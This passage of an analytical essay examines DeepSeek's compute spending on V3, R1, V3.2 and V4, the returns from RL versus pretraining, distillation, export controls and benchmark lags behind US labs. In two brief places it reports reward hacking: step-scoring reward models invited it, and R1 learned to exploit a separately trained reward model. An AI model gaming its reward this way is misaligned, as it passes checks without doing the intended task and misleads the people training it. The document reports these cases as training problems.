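So V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend but didn't depart from it. This result depends heavily on the rate of four times a year, which is Amodei's guess. His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68 times a year, which would put V3 far ahead. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, but he credits DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in V3. He finds R1 much less interesting as engineering, since it added a second stage that OpenAI had already shown to work.

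### What R1's 147,000 GPU hours bought

To judge whether the second stage was a good use of compute, we can ask what the same GPU hours would have achieved in pretraining. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens:

- 147,000 ÷ 180,000 ≈ 0.82 trillion more tokens
- 0.82 ÷ 14.8 ≈ 5.5% more data, and so 5.5% more pretraining compute
- log₁₀(1.055) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3% of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale

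Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares many models' scores with their training compute. Above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute raises the score on GPQA Diamond by about 12 percentage points. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the rise is about 17 points, with much more scatter. At these rates, 5.5% more pretraining compute would have raised V3's score by about 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 on the hardest MATH problems.

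Even these small gains are probably overestimates. Developers who use ten times the compute usually make the model larger as well as training it on more text, but here only the text would grow. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and better designed, which could make the trend steeper than compute alone would.

Denain gives no slope for AIME, but the conclusion there doesn't depend on one. If AIME scores rose by 50 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the extra tokens would have added 1.2 points. R1 scored 40.6 points above V3. The next table shows R1's gains on other tests and how much of the distance between V3 and o1 they covered. (Chinese SimpleQA and IF-Eval have no published o1 score in DeepSeek's comparison.)

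| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | Change | Share of V3's gap to o1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | +40.6 | 102% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 65.9% | +29.7 | 109% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 2,029 | +895 | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | +12.4 | 75% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% | +2.3 | 70% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6% | 53.3% | +3.7 | 31% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | +5.2 | 24% |
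| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% | −2.8 | |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% | −4.3 | |

Moving compute into the second stage greatly raised scores in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer. At Denain's rate, gaining 12.4 points on GPQA Diamond through pretraining would have taken about 11 times V3's pretraining compute, or some 26 million extra GPU hours, compared with the 147,000 that DeepSeek used. Per GPU hour, the second stage raised this score more than 40 times as much as a little more pretraining would have.

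SimpleQA is a less clear case. Training on 5.5% more text would have matched the 5.2-point gain only if SimpleQA scores rose by over 200 points for every tenfold increase in compute. In that narrow sense, the hours were better spent on RL and fine-tuning even here. But three quarters of the gap to o1 remained, and RL that rewards correct answers in mathematics and code is unlikely to teach a model obscure facts it never learned. Most of those facts would have to come from more pretraining or better data.

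R1 does worse than V3 on the last two tests in the table. Most of the drop on Chinese SimpleQA came during the final RL stage, when the model's score fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. That stage included rewards for being helpful and harmless, so the drop may have more to do with what DeepSeek rewarded than with RL itself.

#### Why the return does not extend to all of pretraining

The 40-to-one return applies to a small amount of RL on top of a finished base model. RL had failed on DeepSeek's smallest models, so the company could not have trained a much weaker base model and made up for it with RL.

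DeepSeek could have moved more compute to the second stage than it did. A tenth of V3's pretraining would have been 266,000 GPU hours, enough to almost triple the second stage's compute. By Denain's trend, V3 would have lost only about half a point on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek says the keys to this kind of training are compute, hard questions and a reliable way of checking answers. In January 2025, good questions and a working method were probably scarcer than GPU hours.

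R1 also shifts compute from training to use, so its owner pays for long answers every time it runs. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem used more tokens than R1 and barely helped.

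DeepSeek generated R1's fine-tuning data at a rate of at least 225 tokens per second per chip. At 225, 147,000 GPU hours produce about 119 billion tokens. The roughly 8,000 extra tokens per problem would use that up after about 15 million answers. A service with millions of users would reach that number quickly, although easy questions need far fewer tokens and a busy service probably generates them faster. The stage that took little compute to train therefore adds more when the model is in use, which matters to a developer short of chips.

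### Whether the move favours the follower

A method can be an excellent use of the follower's compute without bringing the follower any closer to the leader, since the leader can use it too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out this argument in a simple model. The performance p that a developer gets from an investment i is

p = f(i)

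where f combines the price of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. When either improves, f rises for every level of investment. This has an access effect: reaching a given performance gets cheaper, so more developers can do it. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, and in 2021 about $5. It also has a performance effect: a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The leader benefits from the second effect as much as anyone, and so stays ahead.

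On Denain's GPQA trend, a leader with ten times a follower's compute scores roughly 12 points higher. Suppose a new method then helps whoever adopts it as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If the follower adopts it first, the two are level until the leader adopts it too. If the leader adopts it first, its lead doubles to 24 points, then returns to 12 when the follower copies the method.

OpenAI developed a reasoning model before DeepSeek did. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models improved as much on GPQA and two mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the pretraining compute. It frames the question as how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The figure for V3 and R1 on GPQA is 11, so OpenAI and DeepSeek seem to have got about the same multiple from reasoning training.

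DeepSeek's own benchmark results allow a more direct test. If the second stage favoured DeepSeek, R1 should compare better with o1 than V3 does with GPT-4o. The table shows DeepSeek's score minus OpenAI's for each pair:

| Benchmark | V3 minus GPT-4o | R1 minus o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +29.9 | +0.6 |
| MATH-500 | +15.6 | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Codeforces rating | +375 | −32 |
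| SWE-bench Verified | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | +33.6 | −8.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | +9.2 | −4.2 |
| MMLU | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| DROP | +7.9 | +2.0 |
| SimpleQA | −13.3 | −16.9 |

R1 compares less favorably with o1 than V3 does with GPT-4o on all ten benchmarks. The same is true on the Capabilities Index, where V3 scores 4.3 points above GPT-4o and R1 scores 3.0 points below o1.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek. OpenAI had seven months between this version of GPT-4o and this version of o1, and probably improved other things too. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart and share a base model. V3 had also already benefited somewhat from reasoning training, which makes R1's gain look smaller. On MATH-500, both reasoning models score above 96%, so neither could lead by much. Even so, these results don't suggest that the reasoning stage helped DeepSeek more than OpenAI. On AIME,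 V3 was 40 points below o1 and R1 was level with it, so the reasoning stage did keep DeepSeek from falling far behind.

#### While the leader has barely scaled the new stage

The follower can narrow the ratio for a time if the leader hasn't yet put its extra compute into the new stage. In January 2025, Amodei thought the industry was at such a temporary "crossover point", where all developers were spending little on RL and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

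Eight months later, DeepSeek published figures showing that R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000 at the assumed rental price, which is within the range Amodei gave. There is no such figure for OpenAI. Amodei thought that R1 and o1 were at similar scale, but nothing in his essay indicates that he had access to OpenAI's accounts.

Patel and colleagues also thought that early gains from reasoning came easily, but they argued that R1 must have needed a lot of compute, especially to generate its synthetic data. DeepSeek later reported that generating this data took 5,000 GPU hours, which contradicts their argument about compute and strengthens their view that the early gains came easily.

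Amodei expected the opportunity to close because companies were working quickly to raise spending on RL to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. At $2 an hour, a $200 million run takes 100 million GPU hours, about what 11,400 chips supply in a year. A follower with 10,000 chips couldn't match that in a year, even if it used them for nothing else.

#### When the gains depend on scale

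Some methods also help more when a developer has more compute. Sanderson and colleagues call these compute-dependent, and call methods that help about equally at every scale compute-independent. They trained small language models with several methods of each kind. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. Models trained with the compute-dependent methods did worse than the baseline at small sizes and caught up only as they grew. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar test on a model of about 165 million parameters. It counts layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, as compute-independent because developers of much smaller networks already benefited from it in 2016.

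By this definition, RL for reasoning depends on compute, since it failed on DeepSeek's smallest models and worked on its larger ones. Mixtures of experts also depend on compute, because Sanderson and colleagues place their greatest benefits above about 10^23 FLOP. V3's pretraining used more than 30 times that amount, so DeepSeek had enough compute for both methods. A follower with a hundredth of DeepSeek's compute might not have enough. Neither method gives a follower an advantage over a leader with a still larger base model.

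Pilz and colleagues discuss two conditions that could change the balance. One is a performance ceiling, as on MATH-500, which lets others catch up once the leader can't improve further. The other is unequal access to new methods, which they think usually favours the leader. Large developers can hire the best researchers and have become secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy its improvements "almost immediately". If they did, OpenAI could combine V3's savings with its own unpublished ones, while DeepSeek would have only its own savings and whatever it could work out about OpenAI's.

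### How much copying and distillation narrow the gap

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up for the shortfall through efficiency. It considers three possible routes, and for each it counts an efficiency gain only if the gain helps the follower more than the leader.

Out-innovating the leaders is the least promising option. A shortage of chips may push researchers towards risky ideas that save a lot of compute, and the essay credits DeepSeek with several good ones, though reasoning models came from OpenAI. But testing ideas also takes compute, and junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

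Copying is more plausible, because a follower that knows something is possible can skip part of the search. The essay's best example is an academic team that came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 within about seven months, with only a general description of how it worked. The team's model scored 80.3% on one measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used an estimated half as much compute.

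R1 fits this pattern, but DeepSeek still had to work out its own training method. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two methods that failed. One was to train a model to score each step of an answer, which proved hard to do reliably and invited reward hacking. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and was used in the Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that long reasoning worked, but evidently not how to train a model to do it.

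Copying known methods mainly reduces the compute needed for experiments. It therefore helps explain how DeepSeek managed with an R&D budget that may have been 12 to 190 times smaller than OpenAI's, but explains less of the tenfold ratio between final runs. The essay also points out that copying takes time, since even a company that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders can copy each other faster. Epoch AI reports, only from word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

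The essay rates distillation highest. It estimates "weakly" that training on a leader's outputs narrows a tenfold gap several times over without closing it. The evidence comes from different settings:

- The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so a factor of six is an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are much worse at recalling facts.
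- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the students saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and far more on MATH.

DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model can be used to check the estimate. The distilled version scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, and the version trained with RL scored 55.0%. By Denain's trend, that 7.1-point gap is worth about four times the pretraining compute, which agrees with "several times". DeepSeek trained the students only on finished text, so an outsider with enough of R1's answers could have done the same. The essay's notes wrongly describe the experiment as distillation with access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which an outsider can't normally get.

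A factor of four would cover most of what remains of V3's tenfold ratio after average progress, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek obtained it from outside. DeepSeek used its own R1-type model to train V3 in mathematics. A leader can distil from its own models just as well, so that part doesn't narrow the ratio. For R1, DeepSeek could not simply collect o1's reasoning, as anyone can now collect R1's, because OpenAI showed users only the final answer.

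At the essay's assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens from Claude, but DeepSeek only 1.5 billion. According to the essay, distillation alone probably does not explain reasoning models, which still need large-scale RL of their own.

### What DeepSeek shows about export controls

R1 set off an argument about whether export controls on chips had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Sanderson and colleagues make the more modest claim that even the best hardware controls can't completely stop progress, because better algorithms keep increasing what the available chips can do.

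The modest claim is well supported, because DeepSeek trained a model at GPT-4o's level on 2,048 chips, and only a very strict export control could keep a large country from obtaining that many. But V3 mostly reflects what the weaker 2022 rule allowed, so it provides little evidence of how well the 2023 rule works.

To show that export controls speed up progress, one would have to show that DeepSeek would have made less progress with more chips, not just that it was efficient. Some of V3's engineering was clearly a response to the controls, especially the work to hide delays from the H800's slow links, but that work only recovered speed DeepSeek would not have lost on an H100. The savings from the mixture-of-experts design, 8-bit arithmetic and a smaller attention cache are useful on any chip. Patel and colleagues say that leading American labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some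 time, without facing export controls.

DeepSeek's founder also describes the chip shortage as a hindrance. Sanderson and colleagues quote him as saying that money was never the problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If the export controls did lead DeepSeek to better methods, American companies could use those methods on far more chips, because DeepSeek published them.

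A weak point in Amodei's defence of the controls is his claim that DeepSeek's success is unsurprising because the company was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American ones. He bases this on the report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he guesses is within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and he gives xAI's Colossus cluster as an example. But counting chips leaves out most of the difference between Hopper models. Weighted by arithmetic speed, the 50,000 are worth about 24,500 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 to 150,000 H100s would be four to six times as large. If the leaked transcript is right that DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100 equivalents before the spring of 2026, the cluster would be more than ten times as large.

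DeepSeek was therefore probably much more constrained than Amodei assumed. That makes V3 and R1 more impressive, and it means that a large chip shortage had set DeepSeek back only some months by early 2025. It also suggests that the export controls were limiting DeepSeek's access to compute, as Amodei wants.

His main argument doesn't depend on the 50,000 chips. He writes that the controls were meant to keep China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most advanced systems to need in 2026 and 2027, not a few tens of thousands. He argues that a hundred billion dollars' worth of chips can't be hidden the way a billion dollars' worth can.

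How well chip restrictions work depends on how many chips the important stage of training needs. R1-Zero and R1 needed 512 chips for the equivalent of 12 days. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $15 million, and border controls can't reliably stop a purchase that small. An RL run that occupies 11,400 chips for a year needs about $340 million worth of chips at the same price, in addition to those used for pretraining and serving users. A chip shortage can prevent a run of that size.

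## Testing the judgement on V3.2 and V4

When R1 came close to o1, nobody had yet put much compute into RL, according to Amodei and to Patel and colleagues. If they were right, DeepSeek's later models should have needed more RL and still trailed the leaders, who could scale it up too. Both happened. DeepSeek raised post-training to more than a tenth of the pretraining cost for V3.2, and US government testers put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. But the lag hasn't clearly grown since R1, which is a little surprising given how much more compute the leaders have.

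### A larger share for post-training in V3.2

DeepSeek made V3.2 by training V3.1-Terminus, a later descendant of V3, on another 946 billion tokens rather than pretraining a model from scratch. That is about 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If the pretraining cost means V3's 2,664,000 GPU hours, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU hours, or $533,000 at the usual $2 per hour. R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU hours, or 5.5% of V3's pretraining.

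DeepSeek gives only this lower bound and defines it loosely. The 10% refers to all post-training in the paper's introduction but to RL alone in the results section. It is also unclear whether the pretraining cost includes the extra 946 billion tokens.

DeepSeek's explanation for the increase supports the idea that R1's advantage was temporary. DeepSeek, which develops open models itself, writes that the gap between open and closed models "appears to be widening", and one reason it gives is that open models get too little post-training compute. It also reports that V3.2 kept improving as the RL budget grew, and it expects more compute to bring further gains.

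### What the extra compute went on

DeepSeek first used large-scale RL to train separate specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. A model trained on that data scored slightly below the specialists, and further RL removed the difference. The final model went through thousands of RL steps, so DeepSeek spent compute on RL for both the specialists and the model it released.

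#### Keeping GRPO stable

Long RL runs can become unstable, partly because the model trains on answers that an older version of itself wrote. DeepSeek made four changes to GRPO for V3.2:

- It ignores a below-average answer if the current model has become much less likely to write it than the older version was. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and such an answer is hardly its own any more.
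- It records which experts each token passed through during generation and uses the same ones in training. Generation and training run on different software, which can route the same token differently, and training would then adjust experts that had no part in the answer.
- Generation leaves out very unlikely tokens, and training now leaves out the same ones.
- It corrects the penalty for drifting away from the reference copy. The old estimate could give enormous weight to tokens that the current model had come to consider very unlikely.

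DeepSeek calls the second change crucial for mixture-of-experts models and had used it since the March 2025 update of V3. V3.2's version of GRPO also computes an answer's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. These changes let DeepSeek run RL for longer before training breaks down, but don't teach the model anything by themselves.

#### Sparse attention

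In V3, each new token attends to every earlier token, so long answers get steadily more expensive. V3.2 adds a small component, the "lightning indexer", which scores each earlier token s for its relevance to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j × max(0, q_j · k_s)

Here q_j and w_j come from the current token, k_s comes from the earlier one, and the sum runs over the indexer's heads. The main attention mechanism then uses only the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but this takes little compute because it has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers.

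To train the indexer, DeepSeek froze the rest of the model for 1,000 steps while the indexer learned to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model, including the indexer, for 15,000 steps and found no substantial loss of quality.

The saving matters most for RL, where the model has to generate long answers. By the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, V3's attention takes as much arithmetic as its parameters at about 5,000 tokens of context, and would take more than six times as much at 32,000. If each token attends to only 2,048 others, attention takes about 0.4 times as much arithmetic as the parameters, however long the text gets. Total arithmetic per token at 32,000 tokens therefore falls roughly fivefold, before counting the indexer. The time saved may differ, because generation speed also depends on how fast the chips fetch data.

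#### Tasks for agents

R1 had little RL on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to evaluate. For V3.2, DeepSeek built about 85,000 agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The tasks are 24,667 software bugs from GitHub, 50,275 search questions, 5,908 problems that require running code, and 4,417 general tasks set in 1,827 artificial environments.

To build the artificial environments, a model collects data, writes tools for using it, and invents a task along with a program that checks the answer. It then makes the task harder step by step. One example is to plan a three-day trip in which the price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveller may spend on meals. A plan that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, since a model can't learn from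 RL on a task when every attempt fails.

RL on these artificial tasks alone raised scores on three tests of tool use that were not part of the training, while RL restricted to code and search did not. So the variety of tasks helped here, and someone has to build varied tasks before a model can train on them, however much GPU time is available.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, V3.2 scored 73.1%, compared with 49.2% for R1. GPT-5 scored 74.9% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%. DeepSeek ran V3.2 with its own software, so small differences mean little, but the 24-point gain over R1 is far too large to be due to the software.

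### The Speciale variant and the limit of RL

DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, to see how much it could gain from longer reasoning. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data, added material on mathematical proofs and reduced the penalty for long answers. The next table shows DeepSeek's results, with the average answer length, in thousands of tokens, in brackets. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many fields.

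| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.6% (13) | 95.0% (15) | 93.1% (16) | 96.0% (23) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 88.3% (16) | 97.5% (16) | 92.5% (19) | 99.2% (27) |
| Codeforces rating | 2,537 (29) | 2,708 (22) | 2,386 (42) | 2,701 (77) |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.7% (8) | 91.9% (8) | 82.4% (7) | 85.7% (16) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26.3% (15) | 37.7% (15) | 25.1% (21) | 30.6% (35) |

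Speciale beats Google's Gemini 3 Pro in both mathematics competitions and matches it on Codeforces, but uses 3.5 times as many tokens on Codeforces. On the last two tests, which depend more on knowledge, it scores six or seven points lower despite using about twice as many tokens.

Speciale also reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics (35 of 42 points) and informatics (492 of 600). These scores took even more compute per problem. For the informatics olympiad, DeepSeek generated 500 candidate programs per problem, filtered them, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. For mathematics, the model wrote, checked and revised its proofs until it gave them full marks or reached the maximum number of revisions.

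DeepSeek attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than the leading closed models, and says it plans to increase pretraining compute. RL had brought V3.2 near the frontier in mathematics but not in knowledge, the same pattern as in R1's results against o1 a year earlier.

### V4 went back to pretraining

V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

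6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times V3's 3.3 × 10^24 by the same rule. At the speed of V3's pretraining, it would take 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips would need more than five months for it, and 10,000 chips would need about 33 days. These are only illustrations, because in the sections on pretraining setup and post-training in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek gives no GPU hours. Its disclosures have become thinner with each generation:

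| Model | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| V3, R1-Zero and R1 | 2,664,000 GPU hours | 5,000 GPU hours for V3, 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 |
| V3.2 | V3's, plus later training that includes 946 billion tokens | More than 10% of the pretraining cost |
| V4-Pro | Parameters and tokens only, so FLOP but not GPU hours | No hours, dollars or share |

We therefore cannot tell whether RL's share rose or fell from V3.2 to V4, but the absolute amount very probably rose. If post-training had stayed at a tenth of pretraining, it would have taken about 790,000 H800 hours, five times as many as R1-Zero and R1 combined.

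DeepSeek's comparison of its base models is a good test of its claim that V3.2 lacked knowledge because it had too little pretraining compute. These models had no RL training, and SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric both test whether a model can recall facts. The compute figure for V3.2 is Epoch AI's estimate, and the other two come from the rule of six.

| Base model | Active parameters | Pretraining FLOP | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
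|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 37 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 28.3% | 27.1% | 65.5% | 60.5% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 30.1% | 33.9% | 68.3% | 57.4% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 55.2% | 62.6% | 73.5% | 64.5% |

V4-Pro almost doubled V3.2's score on SimpleQA Verified but gained only four points on MATH. V4-Flash trained on nearly as many tokens as V4-Pro and scored 25 points lower on SimpleQA Verified, so most of the gain came from the larger model and hardly any from the additional text. A larger model uses more FLOP per token, and RL offers no obvious way to avoid that extra compute.

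DeepSeek also kept getting more efficient. V4-Flash beats V3.2's base model on most of DeepSeek's tests with about two thirds of the compute. Most of V3.2's pretraining dates from 2024, so this is progress over more than a year. The two-thirds figure understates the efficiency gain because V4-Flash is the better model.

### Merging specialists by on-policy distillation

V4's post-training begins much like V3.2's. For each domain, DeepSeek fine-tunes a copy of the base model on examples and then trains it with GRPO. It also trains separate specialists for different lengths of reasoning. For tasks with no simple check, the model grades answers against written criteria, and RL improves both its grading and its answers, so DeepSeek no longer needs a separately trained reward model like the one R1 learned to exploit.

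DeepSeek then replaced V3.2's final RL stage with on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. Here the student writes the answer, and the teacher shows, for every token, what probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. With more than ten teachers, the student is trained to minimise

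L(θ) = Σ_i w_i × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Ei)

where π_θ stands for the student's probabilities, π_Ei for those of specialist i, and w_i for the weight of that specialist. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At one position in the text it is

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_E) = Σ_v π_θ(v) × log(π_θ(v) / π_E(v))

summed over every token v in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them. Suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero once the student agrees with the teacher. This version is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The penalty is greatest when the student favours a token that the teacher considers very unlikely.

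The student gets far more information from each answer than in GRPO, which gives a whole answer one score. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the student learns nothing from GRPO, but a teacher can still correct each answer token by token. The compute per token is about the same because a teacher of equal size replaces GRPO's reference copy, so any saving has to come from needing fewer answers.

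DeepSeek also changed the answer-generating system that had left R1-Zero's chips idle much of the time. V4 uses 4-bit weights for its experts when generating, so the chips fetch less data. At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens. A scheduler can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, and unfinished answers resume where they stopped. Restarting them would bias the model towards short answers, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption.

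#### What counts as V4's post-training

DeepSeek does most of V4's RL on the specialists, so counting only the final merging stage would leave it out. If ten specialists each used as many GPU hours as R1-Zero, they would add about 1 million hours, or 13% of the 7.9 million estimated for pretraining. V3's compute figures had the same problem on a smaller scale, since the 5,000 GPU hours for its post-training couldn't have included training its R1-type teacher.

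The merging stage requires the teachers' probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so DeepSeek must run the teachers itself. The examples it used to fine-tune the specialists could still have included answers from American models.

#### Where the method may fall short

*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this way of merging specialists on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the kind of mathematics they had trained on. They scored 2% to 16% below their starting model on harder problems outside their training range. They scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on tasks that required two separately taught skills, such as coding with very long documents.

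Mixed RL, the method that DeepSeek abandoned, caused even more forgetting in these experiments. Combining stronger teachers with broader data eliminated the forgetting. V4 is a far larger model with a much wider range of training tasks, so it may not have the problem, but the results are a reason to look closely at how it does on unfamiliar tests.

### How far behind V4 is

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier by about three to six months. It bases this on reasoning benchmarks, where V4-Pro in its most thorough mode scores above GPT-5.2 and slightly below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

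CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and arrived at about eight months. It found V4 similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before. CAISI's method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success depends on the difference between them:

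p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scores 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means that its odds on a given task are about 12 times as high. The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
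|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Translating programs between languages | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | 32% | 71% |

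V4 is close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, but far behind on the last three tests, which don't appear in DeepSeek's paper. The abstract puzzles and PortBench are not public, so developers would have struggled to prepare for them. CAISI may be biased, because the US government has directed it to evaluate Chinese models, according to its parent agency, NIST. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. Eight months is the better estimate of V4's overall lag, though DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months may be fair for mathematics and similar reasoning.

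Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a comparable figure for 2025:

| DeepSeek model | Latest leading model it had reached | Lag in months | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | o1-preview | 4 | Epoch AI |
| V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | Epoch AI |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 | CAISI |

DeepSeek's lag looks fairly stable, with R1's four months behind o1-preview at the low end of the range. The table is weak evidence of a steady increase, because the last row uses different tests and DeepSeek took five to nine months to match o1 itself. CAISI also finds that the American frontier has tended to lead the Chinese one by about eight months, close to Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023.

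That stability needs explaining, because V4-Pro took three times V3's compute after 16 months, while the largest training runs may have grown much faster. The *International AI Safety Report* puts their growth at fivefold a year. At that rate, they would have grown about 8.5-fold in the same 16 months, and the tenfold ratio would have become almost thirtyfold. Either DeepSeek's efficiency made up for most of the difference, or the leaders' pretraining grew more slowly than the general trend. OpenAI's data suggest slower pretraining growth, at least until the end of 2025.

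### What OpenAI did with its compute

OpenAI has not published GPU hours for the RL of o1 or its successor o3, so no OpenAI figure is directly comparable to DeepSeek's increase from 5.5% to more than 10%. But in November 2026 it published a measure of its pretraining, the log-perplexity of its base models on unseen text from its own codebase (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure doesn't depend on the RL stage, so it is useful for telling the two stages apart.

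Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to RL. Epoch AI shows a similar rise, with o3 scoring 147.1 in April 2025, four points above the o1 model from the previous December. More than five months later, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp still scored two points below o3.

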